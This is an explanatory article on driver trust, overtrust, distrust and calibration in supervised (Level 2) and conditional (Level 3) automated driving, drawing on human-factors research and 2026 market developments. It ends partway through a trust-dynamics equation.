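# Overtrust, distrust and divided attention in automated driving, and the interfaces meant to correct them

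## What does a car that drives itself still ask of its driver?

Driving automation is technology that does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking for a sustained part of a trip. The car industry sorts these systems on a scale from 0 to 5, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2021. The scale is more useful as a list of what each kind of system leaves for the person in the driver's seat to do than as a ranking of cars from dumb to clever, which is how people tend to read it.

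Under SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, the person in the driver's seat is still driving at Levels 0, 1 and 2, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. A Level 0 feature only warns or steps in for a moment, as automatic emergency braking does. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls the speed, and a Level 2 feature does both at once. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, but the person must drive when the car requests it. A Level 4 car also drives itself only under set conditions, but nobody needs to be ready to take over, as with a robotaxi in a mapped district. A Level 5 car would do the same on any road in any conditions.

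Level 2 (supervised automation) and Level 3 (conditional automation) are the awkward cases, because in both a human and a machine share one trip. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over upon request. The important difference is who is responsible for noticing that something is going wrong. At Level 2 the driver must watch for problems constantly, even though some systems allow both hands off the wheel. A Level 3 system has to detect the problem itself and then alert the driver to take over.

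SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car, so one car can pass through several levels on the way to work. The levels also describe the role a person is supposed to play, which may differ from what that person actually does. In SAE's example, someone who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver, though a negligent one.

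### One motorway trip, driven twice

BMW is a convenient example because it sold both kinds of system for about two years. Anna, a hypothetical driver, is on a German motorway on a dry morning. The road is clear for an hour, then traffic builds into a jam, with roadworks beyond it.

On the first trip, Anna uses supervised automation. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, a press release from before the 2024 launch, describes a Level 2 motorway assistant that steers and keeps its distance at up to 130 km/h while the driver's hands rest. A camera checks that she is paying attention. For an hour Anna has almost nothing to do, but she must keep watching the road. If a lorry ahead sheds a strip of tyre, the car may or may not brake for it, and she has a second or two to decide whether it is coping. Her job is the same in the jam, at a lower speed. At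 the roadworks, where temporary lane lines cross the old ones, she has to suspect trouble before the car shows any sign of it.

On the second trip Anna also has conditional automation, but it makes no difference for the first hour because BMW's Level 3 feature worked only up to 60 km/h, on motorways with a barrier between the carriageways. In the jam, a symbol lights up behind the steering wheel. She presses a button and may then answer e-mails or watch a film on the central display. She doesn't have to watch the road, but she must stay ready to drive, so she can't sleep. Then she reaches roadworks, and the feature does not work in construction zones. BMWBlog noted that it also didn't work at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry cold. Lights and sounds alert her to take over. She has to drop the e-mail, look up, work out which lane is hers and what the cars beside her are doing, and steer. If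 she does nothing, the car brings itself to a controlled stop. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system worked in much the same way and gave drivers 10 seconds to resume control, according to EVMagz.

So Anna's work is long and dull on the first trip, but short and sudden on the second. Oddly, the system with the weaker promise ran at more than twice the speed of the one with the stronger promise.

Researchers have names for the parts of the second trip. A takeover request is the signal that calls Anna back to driving, and the lead time is the time between that signal and the moment when the automation can no longer cope. Her e-mails are a side task, which is anything a driver does other than driving, called a "non-driving-related task" in research papers. A multimodal interface uses more than one sense. BMW's lights and sounds are a modest example, and designers have also tried vibration and even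 smell. An attentive interface detects what the user is paying attention to and uses that to determine when and how to interrupt. It might hold back an unimportant message until Anna has finished her sentence.

Getting the driver to take back control was already a recognised design problem when Level 3 cars were still prototypes. *Automotive User Interfaces in the Age of Automation* (Riener, Boll and Kun, 2016), a report on a week-long seminar of academic and industry researchers, lists it among three core challenges for the field. Another is turning the car into a place for work and play. The two goals conflict, because a side task good enough to be worth having will also be hard for a driver to leave.

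### What is on sale in December 2026

Supervised automation has become common. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars have it, up from 16.2% in 2020, according to Gasgoo's *Smart Driving Installation Rate Exceeds 70%, Trust Test Has Just Begun* (2026), which cites a ministry figure from July 2026 for the current share. About a third of new cars there have a version that also follows a navigation route. In the United States, the best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets but remains a Level 2 system despite its name, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) stressed. BMW sells its hands-off motorway assistant in the iX3 as part of a €1,450 package, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

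Mercedes-Benz launched MB.Drive Assist Pro, its rival to Tesla's system, first in China. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the American rollout was to begin in December with early access in selected Californian cities. The system handles traffic lights, pedestrians and construction zones, but the person at the wheel is still legally driving, as Hogan pointed out in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* after 25 minutes in downtown San Francisco.

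Mercedes and BMW, by contrast, have both withdrawn their conditional (Level 3) automation. Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. BMW followed in March 2024 with a system priced at €6,000. BMW confirmed that it no longer offers Level 3, because too few customers chose it for the company to make money. Mercedes told WardsAuto that the 2026 S-Class would get the Level 2 system in the United States while engineers work on a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). SAE Media's *Mercedes Unveils S-Class Amidst Celebrating 140 Years*, however, reported that a Level 3 version would arrive by the end of the year, though the system Mercedes scheduled for California in December is the supervised one. InsideEVs reported that it was unclear what would happen to existing American users, who had been paying $2,500 a year.

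Chinese regulators have approved two Level 3 models, but neither is sold to private buyers. The details come from *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (AI透视镜, 2026), a machine-generated digest, so they deserve some caution. According to the digest, a Changan Deepal may drive itself at up to 50 km/h on congested expressways in Chongqing, and an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on set stretches of road in Beijing. Both must stay in a single lane. Appointed companies operate the cars, and the public can try them only by hailing a ride.

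Several carmakers expect Level 3 to return to the market or reach it for the first time. Changan's general manager forecast mass production by 2027 (Gasgoo, *Zhao Fei*, 2026). Volkswagen is aiming for the same year in China, but its current permit covers tests, not sales (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). But for now, nearly everyone who drives an automated car still has to watch it.

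### Why the leftover work is hard

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned that job in 1983, long before cars could steer themselves. Her short paper "Ironies of Automation" mainly concerned industrial plants, where operators sat at control panels while the process ran automatically. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The rest consists of watching the machine and stepping in when it fails.

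People are poor at both monitoring automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even motivated observers could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use, and an operator who has not been running the process lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. The failures are also likely to be hard cases, since the machine would have handled easy ones. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated plants need more training than operators of manual ones, even though automation seems to make training unnecessary.

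Supervised automation requires the driver to watch the driving and step in when needed. With conditional automation, the driver no longer has to watch but must still step in, without having followed what led up to that moment. Better technology does not obviously help, because a driver whose system fails only once in five years gets neither the practice nor the reason to stay alert that monthly failures would provide.

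Unlike plant operators, drivers such as Anna practise all the time, because they still drive by hand for much of most trips. This is becoming less true of heavy users of automation. One Uber driver in San Francisco estimated to a newspaper that he relies on Tesla's system about 95% of the time. Huawei, which supplies driver assistance to several Chinese brands, said that 60.8% of all distance driven with one recent version of its software was assisted. The first figure is one enthusiast's guess and the second comes from a seller, so neither describes the average motorist, but they show how little manual practice some drivers now get.

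Much of the early research on automation studied pilots, who are in a much better position to supervise it than drivers are. An airline pilot trains on a particular type of aircraft, learns how its automation fails, and regularly rehearses those failures in a simulator. The pilot also flies with a second pilot, and at cruising height they often have minutes to sort out a problem. A driver typically gets a manual and has seconds to react. Rivian, an American maker of electric cars, is a partial exception. According to The Daily Car News' *Rivian opens Autonomy Early Access Program* (2026), owners must pass a driving safety review before they can test its new point-to-point system, though the review screens drivers rather than training them.

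Drivers also differ from one another far more than pilots do. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 1,137 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, who had cars of about twenty brands. Even this sample was narrow, because four in five were men and the researchers had recruited at Tesla charging stations, in owners' clubs and among Toyota's staff. The wider public is presumably more varied and less well informed.

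In the same survey, 89% agreed that they always know when the partly automated mode is on, but they had just read a description of the driver's duties. Drivers can also know that a mode is on without knowing where it fails. The names on the market don't make those limits clearer. Mercedes describes its new system as "Level 2++", and Chinese makers have advertised "L2.5" and "L2.9", labels that Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) described as claims that relied on belief rather than verification. SAE's scale has no decimals or plus signs, so a driver using an "L2.9" system has the same duties as a driver using any other Level 2 system.

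A driver who overtrusts the car believes it can do more than it can, and may stop watching the road. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, 1% said they rarely monitor the road under automation, and another 1% said they sleep. A driver who distrusts the car believes it can do less than it can, and may leave the system off or take over for no reason. In the same survey, 41% agreed that they are at times unwilling to hand over control, though some of that reluctance may be sound judgement about the system's limits. Zhang Xiaoyu, a senior scientist at Changan, blames a lack of trust for the gap between how many Chinese cars have driver assistance and how much it is used.

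The remaining problem is divided attention, when the driver attends partly to the road and partly to a phone, a meal or a conversation. More of the respondents reported texting, making calls and eating with the automation on than when driving by hand. Drivers can do this without trusting the car much, since people also text in cars without automation. Under conditional automation the driver is allowed to look away, and the difficulty begins only when the takeover request sounds.

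## What does it mean to trust a car too much or too little?

Whether a driver trusts a car too much or too little depends on what the car can do. Bonnie Muir, who studied how people supervise industrial machinery, made this comparison central to the subject in 1987. She called adjusting trust to match a machine's real ability "calibration". Kraus and colleagues (2019) applied her idea to automated driving in *The more you know*. They consider trust calibrated when it corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and performance, so that the driver neither relies on the system too heavily nor leaves it unused.

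More trust is therefore an improvement only for a driver who had too little. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from several universities and BMW, criticizes some studies for still aiming to maximize trust regardless of the technology.

Muir based her account of trust in machines on research on trust between people. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), she proposed that people trust a machine if it is predictable and dependable, and if they have faith that it will behave as expected in situations they have not yet faced.

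Ten years after Muir, Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), looked at what people do with automation as well as how they feel about it. By "use" they meant voluntarily switching it on or off. Misuse is relying on it so much that the person misses a fault or accepts a bad decision. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people involved. The operator is then left with whatever tasks remain, which Bainbridge had also criticised. A driver who stops watching after a flawless hour on the motorway is misusing the system, but someone else gave the driver the job of watching it for that long.

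Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms. These are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one situation in 1,000 is a real emergency, and that a collision warning sounds in 99% of emergencies and 1% of harmless situations. Over 1,000 situations, the warning will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false alarms. A driver who switches it off loses a good detector, but the decision is understandable.

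### An attitude and what it rests on

Misuse and disuse are behaviours. To work out how far trust explains them, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, needed a definition that separated trust from behaviour. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or even the state of being at risk. Lee and See defined it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense matters only when something could go wrong and the consequences would be significant. According to Walker and colleagues, Lee and See's definition is now the most widely adopted in research on automated vehicles.

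Lee and See treated trust as an attitude and placed it in a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Anna, the hypothetical driver on the German motorway, believes that her car brakes well for queues, so she trusts it and intends to let it handle the next one. Whether she does may depend on having time to switch the automation on.

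What should she base her trust on? Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the automation does and has done, such as braking smoothly for the last forty queues.
- **Process** is how it works, for example by following painted lane lines.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, perhaps for motorways and nothing else.

People also use one kind of information to infer another. A driver who has only seen the car perform well on clear roads has no particular reason to expect trouble at roadworks, but if they also know that the car finds its lane by the painted lines, they can predict that two overlapping sets of lines may cause it to misjudge its lane. Trust also tends to be sturdier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

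Muir had expected trust in machines to develop in stages, starting with predictability and ending with faith, as psychologists had described for couples. Muir and Moray later found the opposite order in an experiment, with faith important at the start. Lee and See attribute this to the operators having read a description of the automation's purpose before they had much chance to see it run. Car buyers are often in the same position, having read a brochure before their first drive. A car has no goodwill, so "purpose" here means the designers' intention, which drivers know only if someone has told them.

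Lee and See argue that people decide how much to trust automation partly by reasoning about it, partly by category, for instance by reputation, and above all by feeling. In their model, emotion influences reasoning more than reasoning influences emotion. So a display full of accurate facts may not change trust if it presents them in a form that the driver cannot easily absorb.

In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies published between 2002 and mid-2013 and sorted the sources of differences in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on conditions such as the weather, the traffic and the driver's self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system. Some of it forms before the first drive, from news reports or the brand's reputation, and the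 rest develops with use.

The layers overlap in practice. If Anna grows uneasy in heavy rain, she may be reacting to the rain or remembering how the car behaved last time. Walker and colleagues object that researchers use "situational" and "learned" trust inconsistently, and they propose a simpler division between the expectations a driver brings to the car and the calibration that follows from using it. Under either scheme, judging whether the resulting trust is correct requires comparing it with the car's ability in each situation.

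### Right on average and wrong in the roadworks

In this invented example, a car with supervised automation handles 99.9% of events on a clear motorway, 97% in heavy rain and 80% in roadworks. An event is anything the car must respond to, such as a lorry pulling out. Trust here means the share of events that the driver expects the car to handle. Anna's trust changes with the conditions, while Ben trusts the car equally everywhere.

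| Condition | Events in a month | Car copes with | Expected failures | Ben's trust | Anna's trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear motorway | 900 | 99.9% | 0.9 | 99.27% | 99.9% |
| Heavy rain | 80 | 97% | 2.4 | 99.27% | 97% |
| Roadworks | 20 | 80% | 4.0 | 99.27% | 80% |
| Whole month | 1,000 | 99.27% | 7.3 | 99.27% | 99.27% |

Over the whole month, Ben is perfectly calibrated, because he expects about one failure in every 137 events and that is the actual rate. But on the clear motorway the car fails only once in 1,000 events, so he trusts it slightly too little. In roadworks he trusts it far too much, because it fails once in five events, 27 times as often as he expects. Roadworks account for 2% of the month's events but more than half of its failures.

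The error leads to more missed failures when attention is limited. Suppose that each driver can watch only half of the events, and that a driver who is watching catches any failure. Ben sees no reason to watch one stretch more closely than another, so he watches half of the events in every condition and misses half of the failures, about 3.7 a month. Anna watches all 100 events in rain and roadworks and 400 on the clear motorway. The 500 clear-road events she doesn't watch contain about half a failure. With the same average trust and the same amount of watching, she misses about one-seventh as many failures as Ben. Supervised automation requires constant watching, which neither driver manages, but people who can't keep that up for hours still miss fewer failures if they focus on the conditions where the car is more likely to fail.

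Ben's average also depends on his route. If roadworks spread until they account for 200 of the 1,000 events, with 720 on clear motorway and 80 in rain, the car copes with only 95.7% overall. The car has not changed, so Anna's three figures are still correct, but Ben's is now wrong even as an average.

Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Ben's trust has no resolution, because he gives everything from 80% to 99.9% the same trust. Lee and See also describe two forms of specificity. With functional specificity, a driver can trust the car's distance-keeping more than its steering. With temporal specificity, trust changes as quickly as the car's ability does. If Anna needs ten minutes to become wary, she will have left a two-kilometre stretch of roadworks long before her trust has fallen.

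People's trust can be quite specific to individual functions. In experiments by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated juice-pasteurisation plant with several automatic controllers, and a fault in one did not lower trust in the others that worked independently of it. Drivers may find it harder to learn which conditions they can trust a car in, because they may rarely meet the difficult ones. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a van. *Trust in Technology as a Safety Aspect in Highly Automated Driving* (Wintersberger and Riener, 2016) quotes its driver as saying that "when the car slows down correctly 1,000 times, you trust it". In the invented car above, a driver who had met only clear motorway would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 events without a failure, but that record would give the driver no evidence about how the car handles roadworks.

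### Relying without trusting

Ben is driving home at eleven at night after a twelve-hour shift. He thinks poorly of the car's automated steering, but he switches it on because he is too tired to steer. He relies on the system heavily even though he has little trust in it. Explaining its limits to him would achieve little, because he already knows them.

Dzindolet and colleagues included such cases in their framework. They proposed that fatigue, boredom and a heavy workload all make a task more burdensome to do oneself, and that people rely more on automation as the burden grows. They only predicted the effect of fatigue, but they had evidence on workload. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants who also had two other tasks to do by hand relied too heavily on an automated monitoring system, while those who only had to supervise the automation did not.

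Conversely, a driver can trust the car and still drive manually, perhaps because the road is pleasant or switching the system on is a nuisance. Self-confidence also affects this choice. In experiments described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw a computer's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own decisions or the computer's. Even among students who had learned that the computer had done far better, 81% chose their own.

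When participants in one of these experiments explained such choices, only 23% said it was because they trusted the computer less than themselves. Others wrote that it seemed fairer to earn a reward by their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people compare the machine with themselves before they rely on it, and that feelings of control and obligation also affect the choice. Two drivers with equal trust in the same car may therefore use it differently if one is more confident in their own driving. Lee and See cite a supporting study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding the way themselves.

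Complacency is harder to define because the literature uses the word in several senses. Dzindolet and colleagues quote Wiener's early definition of it as a state of mind with "a low index of suspicion". This is nearly the same as overtrust, and many authors treat the two as synonyms. Neville Moray's work suggests a more useful standard, by which people supervising a machine are complacent if they check it less often than the risk of failure warrants, given the effort of checking.

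On this definition, overtrust and complacency can occur separately. A driver who believes that the car never fails overtrusts it, but may still watch the road because a camera sets off a warning whenever they look away, and so not be complacent. Another driver may be complacent despite judging the car's ability correctly, for example by reading a text message in roadworks while knowing that the car copes with only four in five events there.

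Under Moray's standard, a missed failure also does not prove complacency, since even a well-judged pattern of checking will occasionally miss something. Researchers would have to show that the person checked too rarely for a machine of that reliability. This is less of an excuse on a motorway, where a single missed failure can kill.

A trusting temperament doesn't seem to be the cause either. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman devised a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency. In a task where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored as more prone to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored as less prone detected only 18.7%. Lee and See speculate that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say the idea needs testing.

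### Is distrust only a lack of trust?

Lee and See define distrust as a shortfall of trust. By that definition, even Ben distrusts his car on the clear motorway, by about 0.6 of a percentage point. In everyday English, though, distrust means an active suspicion that the other party will do harm. Two people might both leave the automation switched off for different reasons. One has never tried it and has no opinion, while the other has watched videos of crashes and is convinced that it will steer into a barrier. A low trust score may not describe both of them.

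Scholars who study organisations have disagreed since the 1990s about whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes or opposite ends of a single scale. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed in *Trust and distrust* that they are separate, so a person can feel both towards the same party at once, and low trust need not mean high distrust. A driver who trusts the car's braking but distrusts its steering might seem to feel both at once, but defenders of the single scale could reply that this driver has two opinions about two functions.

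Much of the argument about automation concerns a questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) describes how they built it from words that people associated with trust or distrust. The questionnaire has twelve statements, five of which concern distrust. Researchers usually treat it as one scale, so agreeing with a statement about suspicion counts as low trust.

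Spain and colleagues tested that practice in 2008 with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that rise and fall together. According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust in AI, the result supported the view that trust and distrust are related but separate attitudes. The survey also cites studies in which the two coexisted among users of online banking and online shops.

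Defenders of the single scale can plausibly argue that wording alone could produce the second factor. People tend to answer negatively worded statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject, and the statements about distrust are the negative ones. Walker and colleagues note that this problem is familiar from other fields, and that the idea of two dimensions did not hold up when Alarcon and colleagues examined people's general propensity to trust. *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) reports the same two-factor pattern for AI systems but leaves open whether it is real or an artefact. The paper also quotes an objection from Schoorman and colleagues that if trust and distrust are opposites, treating them as separate adds little.

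Saunders and colleagues used a method less affected by the wording problem. They asked 56 people in two organisations to sort cards describing their feelings, then interviewed them in depth. The card sort gave little support to the claim that people feel trust and distrust at the same time, but in the interviews people associated the two with different expectations and behaviour. At least among these employees, the evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes looks stronger than the evidence that people hold both at once.

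Showing that distrust predicts something that trust does not would be more informative than another factor analysis of the same questionnaire, which would still have the wording problem. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a 2018 study of information systems at work in which trust and distrust affected different outcomes. Such evidence is scarce partly because few researchers look for it. Only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measured and reported distrust, according to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024). The distinction matters in practice for cars because a driver with no opinion and a driver with strong mixed feelings can get the same middling result on a single scale.

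### Can anyone measure calibration?

The comparison of Ben and Anna assumed that we knew how well the car copes in each condition and had measured trust in the same unit, so that one could be subtracted from the other. Researchers seldom have either figure. A rating of 5 on a seven-point trust scale, for example, doesn't show whether the driver expects the car to handle 90% of events or 99.9%.

Walker and colleagues accept that calibration is in theory an objective measurement of the balance between trust and capability, but argue that in practice researchers judge that balance. They think researchers learn more from these judgements about why and when people use automation than they would from a measurement. In their examples, a well-calibrated driver prepares to take over because they expect the car to ask soon, while a poorly calibrated driver distrusts a car that drives safely and obeys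 the law. They add that nobody has agreed what counts as one "situation" for a driver, or when it begins and ends, which makes it hard to state a success rate for each situation.

By contrast, Wintersberger and Riener proposed in 2016 that a car should measure its driver's trust and correct it with personalised messages if it is too high or too low. They cited early work that linked trust to how often drivers look at the road. Wintersberger also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the two positions evidently don't belong to opposing groups of researchers. But a car that corrects trust automatically needs numerical measures of both the driver's trust and its own ability, and it cannot rely on an expert's judgement of the scene.

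Assessment by judgement also has a weakness. To say that a driver is wrong to distrust a safe car, the assessor must already know that the car is safe, which is a claim about its capability. Rehman (2026) states in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that testing calibration requires comparing trust with independent evidence of how the system performs. Rehman had no such evidence and instead asked 342 users of AI systems in South Korea whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance. Those who trusted their system more also tended to think their trust was better calibrated, but Rehman warns that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration. An overtrusting driver would presumably also think their trust was well calibrated.

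Because trust has no unit, one alternative is to measure errors in behaviour. Dzindolet and colleagues did this in another version of the soldier experiment, in which students saw the computer's verdict before giving their own. The students were wrong 27% of the time when the computer was wrong, which was the measure of misuse, and 13% of the time when it was right, which was the measure of disuse. These figures are objective, but they measure reliance, which can differ greatly from trust, as the example of the tired driver at eleven at night shows.

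Another option is to check only whether trust falls when capability does. Researchers would then need no common unit, only a ranking of conditions, which engineers could supply. A driver who rates the invented car highest on the clear motorway, lower in rain and lowest in roadworks would pass, and Ben would fail. But a driver who expected the car to cope with 60%, 50% and 40% of events would also pass, despite badly underestimating it in all three conditions. Researchers can therefore use a ranking to test resolution, but they still need to know how often the car fails to tell whether a driver trusts it too much or too little overall.

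## How does a driver's trust drift away from what the car can do?

A driver starts with a guess about what the car can do, often based on what sellers say. Driving experience corrects this guess slowly because a good car seldom fails, and in experiments the trust that drivers lose after a failure usually returns within minutes.

### Trust before the first drive

People have opinions even about automated systems that don't exist. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine that each of nine real car brands sold a fully self-driving car. People who trusted a brand also tended to trust its imaginary system, with a path coefficient of 0.65, where 0 would mean no link and 1 a perfect one. In a second survey, drivers wrote down words they associated with five of the brands. One brand was about as familiar as the two most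 trusted ones but was trusted less, and nearly a quarter of the words about it referred to recent unethical events. Knowing about a scandal doesn't help a driver predict where a company's cars will fail to stay in their lane, though it may be a good reason to doubt the company.

The link may be weaker than 0.65. The same people rated each brand and then its imaginary system, so a general liking for the brand could have affected both ratings. Cui and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no effect of brand reputation on trust.

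Product names can also mislead drivers. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported on a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified only by name. According to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), an announcement by IIHS, the insurer-funded institute behind the survey, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", against 33% or fewer for each of the other names. However, Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a hands-on feature, while Cadillac's Super Cruise, another of the five, did allow hands-free driving in the right conditions.

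Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent what its owners believe, a fair objection since the survey covered the general public. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024) covers about 200 regular users each of Autopilot, Super Cruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on than without it. Users of Autopilot and Super Cruise were especially likely to report activities that took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road. Evidently not all owners learn to be cautious, though a survey like this cannot separate the effect of a system's name from the effect of the car.

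In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 drivers the same Level 2 car under one of two invented names. Some drivers were given the name "AutonoDrive" and training that emphasized the car's capabilities. Others were given the name "DriveAssist" and training that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions contained the same basic safety information, and nearly everyone understood that they had to pay constant attention. But the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the car and was more willing to do distracting things while it drove. The difference often remained after about 35 minutes of motorway driving, and in some cases drivers became more confident that the car could handle situations that were beyond it.

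Drivers also behaved differently depending on whether they had learned from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. Those who had seen the demonstration kept their hands and feet away from the controls the most and were the least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly handed back control. They also found their training the most useful.

Singer and Jenness describe two earlier simulator studies that help to show when first impressions last. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave drivers of a Level 3 car an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust. Drivers given the trust-promoting introduction looked away from the road more, responded more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people accurate, flattering or overly negative descriptions of adaptive cruise control, then had them use it on three drives over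 six weeks. Their beliefs became more accurate, and those who had read the flattering description ended up trusting the system least. Presumably the simulated drives exposed the limits that the description had left out, though an ordinary motorway trip may expose none of them.

### What a faultless run teaches

Trust grows quickly at first. In a road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), also summarised by Singer and Jenness, 15 people drove the same route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Their trust and understanding of the system developed mostly in the first five drives, or about three and a half hours, and then levelled off. By then they were also starting to forget some of the system's limits that they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road.

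Three and a half hours is far too little time to learn about rare failures. On a clear motorway, the invented car from the previous section fails once in 1,000 events. Suppose a much better car fails once in 100,000. The table shows how likely each car is to complete a given number of events without a failure.

| Events in a row | Car that fails once in 1,000 | Car that fails once in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
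| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

One car is a hundred times as reliable as the other, but after 100 events they look the same to almost everyone who drives them. Even over 1,000 events, a faultless run is only 2.7 times as likely in the better car. After a faultless run that long, a driver who started with no idea which car they were in should think there is a 73% chance that it is the better one.

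A driver who sees a car handle about 3,000 events without a failure has good evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 events, because a car that failed exactly that often would have only a 5% chance of such a run. Equally good evidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 events takes about 300,000 events. At 1,000 events a month, the driver would need three months in the first case and 25 years in the second. A software update would probably change the car long before then.

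In roadworks, however, the invented car copes with only 80% of events, so it has about a 1% chance of handling all 20 such events in a month. Anyone who often drives through roadworks will soon see it fail. The drivers at risk of trusting it too much are those who seldom drive through roadworks, and those whose car fails so rarely that its record looks perfect.

A driver can also miss a failure that happens in front of them. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard filmed from the driver's seat. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. Most of those without training also had trouble telling when the automatic steering was inactive. If traffic is light when this happens, nothing goes wrong, and the driver may count the episode as another success.

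Trust can even rise without any relevant evidence. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, put 62 students and university employees in a simulated automated car that approached nine urban scenes, such as a pedestrian crossing or a parked bus. The researchers paused the simulation just before the car had to handle each scene and asked participants how sure they were that it could. Participants never found out whether it could, and mostly watched the car drive along empty streets. Yet their general trust in automated vehicles rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale over the session.

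The study mainly aimed to compare these answers with the judgement of three engineers developing the real vehicle, a converted Renault Twizy. The engineers rated the same scenes on a five-point scale. Users and engineers roughly agreed in four scenes. Users trusted the car less than the engineers did at the parked bus, the pedestrian crossing and a roadblock, where the users' median answer was 3 and the engineers' was 4. They trusted it more than the engineers did on a hill (5 versus 4) and at a junction with a crossing lorry (4 versus 3).

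At the junction, the engineers worried that the car might not detect the lorry, but participants could see it plainly and many expected the sensors to detect it too. They seem to have judged partly by how easy the scene looked to a person, which is a poor guide to what is easy for a machine. The engineers' ratings were also only estimates of the car's ability. There were just three engineers, they disagreed widely about a roundabout, and nobody had yet tested the vehicle on the road. The study therefore shows that participants expected more of the car than its developers did in some situations and less in others, and the developers were probably nearer the truth.

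### What a failure does to trust

Lee and Moray (1992) gave the classic account of how trust changes from moment to moment. In their simulated pasteurisation plant, participants could control two pumps and a heater by hand or leave them to the automation. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 60 trials over three days, with pump faults introduced on trials 26 and 40. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell steeply after the faults.

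Lee and Moray summarised the pattern in an equation, which Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, reproduce:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

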